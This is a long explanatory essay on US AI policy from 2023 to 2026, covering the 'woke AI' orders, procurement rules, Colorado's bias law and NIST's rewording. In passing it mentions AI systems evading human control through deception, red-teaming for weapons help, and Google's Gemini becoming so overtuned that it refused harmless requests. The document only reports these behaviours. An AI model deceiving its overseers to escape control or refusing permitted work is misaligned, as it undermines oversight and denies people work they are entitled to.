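# Did AI ethics lose more than catastrophic-risk safety under the "woke AI" agenda?

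## AI ethics, catastrophic-risk safety and the charge of "woke AI"

AI ethics addresses harms from artificial intelligence systems already in use, such as discrimination, unfair decisions, misinformation and loss of rights. Catastrophic-risk safety aims to prevent mass harm from advanced AI, whether because people misuse a model for a biological, chemical or cyber attack or because humans lose control of it. Federal policy under President Joe Biden covered both. Since January 2025, Donald Trump's administration has campaigned against "woke AI", its label for models that it says put diversity goals or progressive views above accuracy. One interpretation is that the campaign harmed AI ethics, while officials partly tolerated work on catastrophic risks and later took it up themselves.

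### Two kinds of harm

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system produces worse treatment or outcomes for a legally protected group. For example, software that ranks job applicants could score women lower than equally qualified men because it learned from a company's past hiring, which favored men. This can happen without anyone intending it, and an auditor can detect it by comparing scores. An article in Tech Policy Press cites a similar real case, in which a recruitment AI, since shelved by Amazon, filtered out qualified candidates from underrepresented backgrounds.

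A general-purpose model might help someone with no scientific training build a biological weapon by talking them through steps that used to require an expert. Millions of people may use the same model without seeing this ability. The harm might never happen, or it might happen once and kill a great many people, so counting past victims is little help in judging the risk. Instead, developers have testers try to get dangerous help out of the model before release, which is called red-teaming.

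AI ethics and catastrophic-risk safety use some of the same methods. Red-teamers can look for discriminatory answers as well as weapons advice, and in both cases somebody has to test a system, publish or report the result, and have the power to make the developer act on it. The two fields also share vocabulary, which has caused trouble. Axios, in *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), traced the phrase "AI safety" to researchers who feared, about a decade earlier, that an advanced AI might develop aims hostile to humanity. As AI came into use in policing, lending and hiring, ethics specialists warned about bias. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies added "guardrails" against lies and hate speech, and by 2024 "AI safety" covered all of these concerns.

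Advocates of the two causes have competed for attention partly because their evidence differs. Ethics researchers can point to people already harmed. The Associated Press, in *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), recalled that police had wrongfully arrested Black men after false face-recognition matches, and that government scientists in Trump's first term found the technology worked unevenly across race, gender and age. Advocates of catastrophic-risk work have relied more on the scale of possible harm. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then an executive at Meta, mocked their urgency by saying that nobody yet had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That objection became harder to defend in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch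 Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

Each side also has reason to worry that the other could hurt its cause. Officials who work on bioweapons have less time for tenant screening. If the public comes to see all AI safety as a progressive project, people who care only about bioweapons lose Republican support they might have had.

Scholars still classify research on AI ethics and catastrophic-risk safety separately. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on race falls in the field, counts work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a problem of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It places 1,778 papers under fairness and discrimination, and concedes that it is "partly true by construction" that race research falls under ethics. Under this division, a government that supports "safety" but defines it narrowly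 would leave out most work on discrimination.

### One order for both

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30 of that year, addressed both AI ethics and catastrophic-risk safety. Its eight guiding principles included that AI must be "safe and secure" and that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights. Its definition of red-teaming also covered both discriminatory outputs and misuse.

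For powerful models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. He told the Commerce Department to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train. The definition covered large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
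- enabling powerful automated cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

Companies had to disclose how they protected a model from theft and how it performed in red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

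The measures against discrimination covered more subjects but were less binding. Biden told the Labor Department to publish guidance within a year for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in AI hiring, which is almost the same as the first example above. He told the housing department to issue guidance on tenant screening, and the Justice Department to bring the heads of federal civil rights offices together to discuss algorithmic discrimination. He only "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for bias.

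The order's section on powerful models imposed a direct duty on AI developers, while its section on civil rights gave work only to agencies. Accounts of the order's fate tend to miss this difference. If the order were repealed, catastrophic-risk safety would lose a binding rule on companies, while AI ethics would lose mostly guidance, coordination and official backing. The civil rights statutes behind that guidance, such as the Fair Housing Act, would stay in force, since a president cannot repeal a statute by order.

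### Revocation and replacement

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda for revocation. The AI order is item (ggg), between one on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening paragraph justifies the whole list by citing diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), open borders and "climate extremism". It doesn't mention AI or argue that test reports on dangerous models were a mistake.

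Trump had given more of a reason during the campaign, when he promised to replace a "dangerous" plan that "hinders AI innovation and imposes radical left-wing ideas" (Brookings, *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*, 2025). The complaint about innovation fits the order's reporting rules, and the one about left-wing ideas fits its equity provisions. Revoking the whole order addressed both complaints, which is one reason it is hard to infer a preference between the two concerns from that day's events.

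Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave the first sign of a preference between the two fields. The order calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The stated purposes of that dominance were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Somebody worried about AI-assisted bioweapons could still appeal to national security, but somebody worried about biased hiring software had no comparable argument unless they could present the bias as ideological.

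Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who heads a Cambridge institute that studies the risks of emerging technologies, told the news site Context in February 2025 that reducing bias would clearly not be a priority. He also worried about his own field, because he thought the push against regulation might encourage leading companies to stop developing their safety and security frameworks.

### How a picture generator became a political symbol

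A particular episode prompted the phrase "ideological bias". In early February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot create images of people. Users who asked for America's founding fathers got men in eighteenth-century dress who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American. Google paused the feature on February 22, after critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024).

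Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people because image generators reproduce the imbalances in the pictures they learn from. The company's own research had found that its system favored men and lighter-skinned faces when asked to show people in various professions. In Google's public explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that over time the model became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

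Critics of "woke AI" had a fair point about Gemini's image generator, because a measure meant to increase diversity had made it less accurate. By Raghavan's account, Google had botched a correction and had not meant to rewrite history, but users who wanted accurate pictures still didn't get them. The mistake was also easy for anyone to see, whereas showing that a hiring tool marks women down takes data and statistics. The New York Post put the story on its cover, and House Republicans shared it with the caption "Joe Biden's America", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*.

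A year later, the episode had become a reason for policy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance recalled Gemini "trying to tell us that George Washington was Black" and promised AI free from ideological bias. In March, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed 15 technology companies about past efforts to "advance equity" in AI. Its chair, Jim Jordan, wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with" them to censor lawful speech. By April, the Associated Press reported, "woke AI" had replaced algorithmic discrimination as the problem the White House and Congress wanted to fix.

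The charge of "woke AI" had expanded beyond false pictures of the founders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, criticized Biden's AI policies for "promoting social divisions and redistribution in the name of equity". When reporters asked for examples, the administration cited a line in a Biden-era research strategy warning that AI without proper controls can worsen inequitable outcomes for individuals and communities. The administration was now using the basic finding of AI ethics as evidence of "woke AI".

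Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, found this ironic. She argued that anyone who believes AI systems carry ideological bias has accepted what researchers on algorithmic discrimination had been saying for years, that systems can absorb bias from the people and data that shape them. She doubted that this shared premise would lead to any collaboration.

### Three readings of what followed

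Some observers expected catastrophic-risk work to survive unharmed, or even to gain from being separated from other causes. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued this shortly after the November 2024 election in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. Ball thought Biden's officials had turned many Republicans against AI safety as a whole by tying technical questions about dangerous models to equity, the environment and much else. Without those ties, the study of major risks could win Republican backing and attract good technical staff. Ball called this an opportunity and said it was not a prediction. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave this view some support. Biometric Update noted that the plan devoted significant space to evaluating models, understanding their inner workings and hardening them against attack.

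Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, concluded after the launch of the same plan that both camps had lost. In Goldman's view, "accelerationists", who want AI built and deployed as fast as possible, had almost entirely displaced both fairness experts and existential-risk researchers. A philosopher writing in the Miami Herald in 2026 reached a similar view on different grounds, arguing that the administration also treats safety standards and limits on use as ideological impositions, so the word "woke" discredits protections well beyond diversity.

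The third reading adds a later change in policy. In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (May 2026), Casey Newton, a technology journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that officials had sneered at safety for a year before Mythos frightened them into considering government review of models before release, an idea they had once mocked. Fortune (2026) likewise found the administration weighing policies broadly similar to Biden's. That summer, CyberScoop judged the administration's scrutiny of frontier models far stricter than Biden's had been. Analysts at CSIS disagreed, concluding from the voluntary cybersecurity order Trump signed in June that Mythos had done very little to change the overall approach.

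These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different dates. Goldman's verdict of July 2025 could fit the first half of Newton's account. Newton and Ball disagree about whether safety lost much in 2025, while Newton and CSIS disagree about whether it regained much in 2026. None of them describes a recovery for AI ethics. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports that, as late as August 2026, civil rights advocates were warning that new federal policies could hinder states from regulating discriminatory AI. A recovery for safety might even add to the damage to AI ethics. Newton reports that critics fear officials could use safety reviews to block models they consider "woke".

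Defenders of the policy would object to counting the end of an equity program as a loss. They would say that if the program made AI less truthful, ending it did the public no harm.

### Four ways to lose

Part of the disagreement comes from people counting different things as losses. Official wording is the easiest to check, since anyone can compare two versions of a document and see whether "discrimination" or "safety" has been removed. Wording is also easy to change and can mean little in practice. But Ball pointed out that some state bills and statutes treated a voluntary federal framework on AI risk as a minimum standard for compliance, so a federal edit to the framework could change what a company must do in Colorado.

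Catastrophic-risk safety had more legal force to lose than AI ethics in January 2025, because the duty to report test results rested on a presidential order, while the ban on housing discrimination rests on an act of Congress. However, an agency must still be willing to enforce that ban against an algorithm.

This work depends on funding and staff. The administration cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants that touched on DEI themes. Axios (2025) reported that it also targeted the federal AI Safety Institute in its mass firings of recent hires in February 2025. Some losses of this kind do not appear in a budget. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist whose skin-tone scale Google uses in its products, thought the scale was secure but said that funding for similar projects in the future could well fall.

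Access to decision-makers is the hardest of the four to measure, and it can move in the opposite direction from the others. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models, which Axios described as a sharp change of course in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Four months later the administration was casting effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement has funded much of the research on catastrophic risk, as the enemy in an online meme campaign, Gold reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026). Officials had adopted a good part of the movement's concern while attacking the people who had raised it.

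## The July 2025 order against "woke AI" and how it was carried out

Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, turned the complaint about "woke AI" into a condition for selling language models to the federal government. Its opening section attacks DEI in sweeping language. The legally binding sections are worded more cautiously, and officials softened some of their requirements further when they wrote the contract terms.

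### What the order requires

The order, published as the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), describes DEI as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort a model's answers. In AI, by its definition, DEI includes:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent races and sexes;
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism;
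- discriminating by race or sex.

Most people in AI ethics would also object to distorted facts and to discrimination. But they study unconscious bias and systemic racism, and "manipulating" representation could describe all of Google's tuning of Gemini, not just the false pictures of the founders.

Trump also cited a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races, and another that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", borrowing a phrase that catastrophic-risk researchers use for human extinction.

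The order allows agency heads to buy only large language models (LLMs) whose developers followed two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is missing or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them.

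That last sentence leaves developers a lot of room. If a model leans left because of the text it learned from, its developer may not have encoded anything intentionally. A developer who did build in a political judgment can still comply by being open about it. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and buy, to let vendors do this by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's question), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. He also told OMB to avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where practicable. Disclosure satisfies only the neutrality requirement, so it doesn't excuse a false answer.

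The order binds federal agencies, including the military departments and government-owned corporations. Its terms apply only to companies that sell to them, and Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. He told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor must pay for taking the model out of service.

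The order covers only LLMs, so it does not apply to most of the software central to older disputes about algorithmic discrimination. A conventional program that scores tenants or job applicants is not covered, even if a federal agency buys it.

### From principles to contract terms

OMB issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on December 11, three weeks after the order's deadline. It requires agencies to include terms on compliance with the two principles in every new solicitation or order for an LLM. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

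The minimum paperwork is light. A vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, user guides, and a channel for complaints, which can be a general inbox. Large developers produce most of these documents anyway.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, a description of what the safety filters block, and the results of bias tests. OMB's example of a bias test is to give a model paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one poem praising a Democrat and another praising a Republican, then compare the answers. Researchers who study racial bias use the same technique when they compare responses to résumés that differ only in the name. Agencies can also ask about red-teaming against biased outputs, so a vendor that had dropped all its work on bias would have little to show them.

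When OMB restated the neutrality principle in its memorandum, it left out the words "such as DEI". The order still contains them, but a contracting officer working from the memorandum has a rule that applies as readily to a right-wing slant as to a left-wing one. OMB also exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both weaknesses come from the order, in which Trump told OMB to avoid being too prescriptive and agencies to revise existing contracts only where practicable.

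The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, proposed stricter terms in a June 2026 draft clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the clause would let the government run unannounced automated tests with its own benchmarks. GSA would have to reveal those benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against a contractor.

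Companies objected strongly to the draft. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said it would be hard to implement because language models produce probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate. The group asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). A coalition of contractors said that firms supplying someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

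GSA largely gave way in the final clause. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it took effect on October 19, 2026, and applies when the government buys chatbots, agents or office software in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), Will found that GSA had dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. They must also tell the government within seven days of any material change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. GSA capped what a contractor owes for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

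Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded to the retreat with "Hallelujah," which Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) quotes in its title. She thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is. She also pointed out that GSA's options are limited while the executive order stands, and that contractors must still, on request, hand over documents and testing methods tied to the principles.

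That same week, on October 20, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, instead told acquisition leaders that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). He sent them templates for soliciting and enforcing the principles, and units may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

### Enforcement so far

No agency appears to have refused or ended a contract under the order by late 2026, though a refusal or a vendor's decision not to bid could have gone unreported. Still, two public disputes give some idea of how officials have used the policy.

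In August 2025 more than 30 groups, most of them critics of Trump's policies, invoked the order against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. They told OMB that Grok was ideologically biased and lacked safety testing, Axios (2025) reported. GSA then signed an agreement that lets every federal agency buy Grok, through March 2027 according to a Public Citizen statement carried by Common Dreams. In a second letter that October, Public Citizen (2025) said Kratsios, the White House science director, had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behavior contradicted the order. This account comes from Grok's opponents, but if it is right, the government offered agencies a product that one of its senior officials thought had broken the order.

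Anthropic, by contrast, lost federal business without any finding under the order. Early in 2026, the company and the Pentagon disagreed over safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump, who had called Anthropic "woke", banned its products across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). But D.C. Circuit judges backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

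The July order would have fit that dispute poorly, because the dispute was about what the military could do with a model and had little to do with slant in its answers. The order would also have given Anthropic time to fix any violation. The label "woke" was used for more than the order covered, and here it was applied to a company better known for catastrophic-risk safety than for work on discrimination.

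### What survived for people affected by federal AI

The rules on agencies' own use of AI matter more to someone denied a benefit by an algorithm. In April 2025 OMB replaced Biden's guidance with two memoranda, one on using AI and the other on buying it. The White House (2025) presented them as a remedy for the bureaucracy that had slowed adoption. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) likewise emphasizes getting agencies to adopt American AI.

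That memorandum nonetheless requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. These duties apply whether or not the system is an LLM. OMB still treated the memorandum as current policy in December 2025, when it told agencies that following both sets of rules would keep humans accountable for decisions involving LLMs.

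The campaign against "woke AI" did not remove every federal protection that AI ethics advocates had sought. Agencies can still test whether their software treats one group worse than another, but how much this helps depends on whether officials look for such differences and act on them.

### The same argument against state law

Order 14365, also from December 2025, extended the argument about truthfulness from federal purchases to state regulation. In the Federal Register text, Trump complained that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias" in models. The only example he named was Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups unequally.

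This could happen in some cases. Suppose a lender's model predicts defaults accurately, and one group defaults more often because its members have lower incomes. The lender could approve both groups at the same rate only by departing from the model's predictions. But Colorado's definition covered only *unlawful* differences in treatment or impact, so an unequal result alone did not meet it. And if a hiring tool has merely learned a company's old preference for men, correcting that improves its assessments of applicants.

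To act against state laws, Trump set several processes in motion:

- The attorney general was to create a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to alter truthful outputs, and to make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides a state law requiring such alterations.

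Trump also asked advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws but leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers, and states' own purchases of AI. This exemption covers only the proposed bill, so the task force could still challenge a child-safety law in court.

State laws on frontier models got no exemption, although Trump left room to add other topics to the exemptions. The order does not name these laws or call them ideological, but it threatens their main tool, disclosure. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Commerce was to identify state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution, and the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. Catastrophic-risk safety therefore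 also stood to lose from this order, but on grounds of burden and free speech.

Some of the order's supporters would make a different distinction. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, wants a federal framework to separate protections "such as child safety and transparency" from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Under that framework, a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans might well survive, but a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would not.

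Colorado repealed its AI bias law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026. The civil-liberties group EPIC said the replacement dropped the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the state attorney general. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reported that lawmakers also left out a DEI provision that the US Justice Department had challenged.

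Under the new law, companies must tell people when an automated tool materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, loans or insurance. Anyone who gets an adverse decision must receive an explanation within 30 days. They can ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data and, to the extent commercially reasonable, review by a person with the authority to overturn the decision. State antidiscrimination law still applies, and courts will divide liability between a tool's developers and users according to fault. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

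Federal pressure and xAI's lawsuit added to a retreat that was already under way, so Trump does not deserve all the credit or blame for this. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law in 2024, and businesses lobbied hard for them. Both chambers passed the replacement by large majorities. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had also written the first law, which he now described to CBS News as "pretty aggressive". The loss for AI ethics was still substantial, because companies no longer have to look for discrimination before it happens, and the people affected have to notice bad decisions and contest them.

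### Is neutrality a workable standard?

Critics' first objection to the July order is that it never defines neutrality. They are right, because the order gives DEI as its only example of an "ideological dogma" and does not explain how to recognize another. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had the same worry about GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content". She supports testing models for bias, but thinks an official could use the phrase to exclude a vendor whose content the government dislikes. The disclosure route makes the missing definition less of a problem for system prompts, since buyers can read them and judge for themselves. It helps less with a slant that a model picked up in training, which might not be described in any document.

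The order's vagueness also supports the charge that it politicizes purchasing. All its examples concern models erring in a progressive direction, and the agreement to supply Grok suggests that officials have worried less about a product accused of other faults. OMB's neutral wording and GSA's retreat weaken the charge. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticized the earlier drafts, thought the final GSA clause left less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to pressure a vendor.

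Defenders of the order can point to evidence that leading models do lean left. A Washington Post analysis, also relayed by 商傳媒, asked chatbots about roughly 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave a right-leaning view alone. These counts do not show which arguments are false, and on some issues the facts may favor one side. But a public agency has good reason to avoid an assistant that argues for one party's positions, and the figures suggest the concern goes well beyond a few embarrassing pictures.

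But they don't show that any company broke the order, which prohibits judgments that developers encode *intentionally*. A political lean can come from the training text or from the preferences of the people who rate a model's answers, so much of the lean that defenders cite may fall outside the order's clearest prohibition.

Defenders also argue that the order governs only what the government buys, and that any customer may set conditions. That is accurate for Order 14319, and even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. The limit is weaker in practice if companies sell agencies the same models they sell everyone else. The defense also does not cover Order 14365, which uses a similar argument about truth to attack rules for private employers and lenders.

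The objection that the order discourages bias correction is harder to settle. Neither the order nor OMB's memorandum forbids developers to measure or reduce racial bias, and OMB lets agencies ask for evidence of such work. But a cautious company reading the order's definition of DEI could conclude that adjusting how a model represents women or minorities is risky and that leaving an imbalance alone is safe. That incentive could work against the order's own goal, because a developer who wanted to move a left-leaning model toward the center would also have to adjust its outputs on purpose, just as Google deliberately adjusted Gemini's.

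## What NIST removed from its AI documents, and what it left

The campaign also affected the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement standards and voluntary guidance for industry. NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the documents that define its AI research partnership. The White House separately told NIST to cut three topics from its main AI risk guidance, but the agency appears not to have published a revised version by early December 2026.

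### The agreement with research partners

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST in 2023, worked with outside researchers through a consortium of more than 280 organizations, each of which signs a cooperative research agreement with NIST. In March 2025, according to press reports, NIST sent members a new agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from them. The new agreement also left out work on discriminatory behavior in models and on labeling AI-generated content, and added "reducing ideological bias" as a priority.

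In April 2025, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Trump's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. NIST had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

The removal of "AI safety" counts against the view that officials were targeting ethics alone, since they could have deleted the two ethics terms and kept a phrase that was still part of the institute's own name. Perhaps they also disliked safety work because they associated it with regulation. Or they may have taken "AI safety" as another name for ethics, an association that Dean Ball thought had already reduced Republican support for safety research. Whatever the motive, someone studying bioweapons risks could no longer point to the agreement's list of skills to show that NIST wanted safety work.

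Ethics researchers still lost more than catastrophic-risk researchers. They lost specific tasks as well as labels, while the reported deletions include no task on weapons or loss of human control. Ethics researchers could work on the new priority by adapting their tests for racial bias to look for political slant, but that work wouldn't reveal whether a model treats women worse than men.

NIST still uses the narrower vocabulary in its invitation to prospective members, last updated on October 20, 2026. It asks for expertise in subjects such as measurement, governance, security vulnerabilities, explainability and psychometrics. It no longer lists AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, AI fairness or red-teaming, which were all on the 2023 list. Both AI ethics and catastrophic-risk safety use red-teaming, but the current list's general entry for testing and evaluation could cover it. The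 current list doesn't include "ideological bias" either.

A change in NIST's wording may not mean a change in its research goals. In the same invitation, NIST now describes the consortium's purpose as promoting "the development of super intelligence". Catastrophic-risk researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and many of them fear its development. In May, NIST had described the same purpose using "AI". The new phrase probably doesn't mark a new research goal, because in September 2026 Trump ordered every department and agency to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

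### A consortium without "safety" in its name

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. Almost a year earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had turned the AI Safety Institute itself into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote American AI. FedScoop described the change as a further move away from safety and traced it to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan.

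The consortium's name suggests a retreat from safety more than its projects do. One of its six task groups restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, a central concern of catastrophic-risk research. Three others cover evaluation methods, draft standards for testing, and documentation templates, and their work could serve either AI ethics or catastrophic-risk safety. None of the six deals specifically with discrimination. The closest is a group that will help NIST build tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, which could include discrimination if NIST chooses.

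If NIST had to restart the chemical and biological group, that work must have stopped. NIST expected all the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, so ethics projects had probably slowed or stopped too. Both fields seem to have lost time, but only biosecurity got its own group when work resumed.

Another group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), has "bias" in its title. Its members will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Ten months after the White House told NIST to remove misinformation from its main AI guidance, NIST was using the word to describe a current project. However, the group's aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST did not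 set it up for members of the public who receive false answers, though they might benefit later.

NIST has also kept working on how to measure what AI helps people do. In November 2026, it asked for public comment on a draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). People who test for dangerous capabilities use "uplift" to mean the extra help a model gives someone attempting, say, a biological attack. The word can also describe help with ordinary work, so the title alone does not show that this is a safety project.

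Consortium members accept limits on what they can say publicly, which could affect critics in either field. Under the amended agreement, members may describe the consortium publicly only in a fixed statement about promoting "innovative and secure" AI. The 2023 statement referred to "trustworthy" AI and its "responsible use". NIST also tells members to submit draft op-eds for review and clearance. A university team that thought NIST was neglecting discrimination or biosecurity might hesitate to write about it.

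### What the Action Plan told NIST to delete

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

That framework, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Congress called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it after three public workshops and two rounds of comments on drafts. Its first part discusses AI risks and what makes a system trustworthy. The second part groups its recommendations under four functions:

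- GOVERN covers who is responsible for risk.
- MAP covers what a system is for and whom it might harm.
- MEASURE covers testing.
- MANAGE covers what to do about the results.

Each function contains numbered outcomes, which an organization can adopt or skip.

Much of what the White House wanted removed from the framework barely appears in it. Its running text never mentions "misinformation" or "climate", and it mentions DEI twice, both times about staffing. The table lists those two passages, others that come close to the banned topics, and the ones that matter most to AI ethics and catastrophic-risk safety.

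| Passage | Subject | Does the instruction cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3 | Priority for workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing risk | Yes |
| Appendix A | DEI experts among the people who design a system | Yes |
| MAP 1.2 | Demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context | Only if read broadly |
| MEASURE 2.12 | Environmental impact of training and running models | Only if read broadly |
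| Section 3.7 | Fairness, harmful bias and discrimination | Not named |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Testing for fairness and bias | Not named |
| Section 1.2.3 | Halting development when catastrophic risks are present | Not named |

Read literally, the instruction would require NIST to reword one category and delete one item from a list of professions. A company following the edited framework would still test its systems for bias and record the results.

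Even that small edit could remove advice unrelated to DEI if NIST deleted the whole GOVERN 3 category. The category also includes an outcome on defining who oversees an AI system and how people and AI share responsibilities. People worried about losing control of AI would want to keep that advice.

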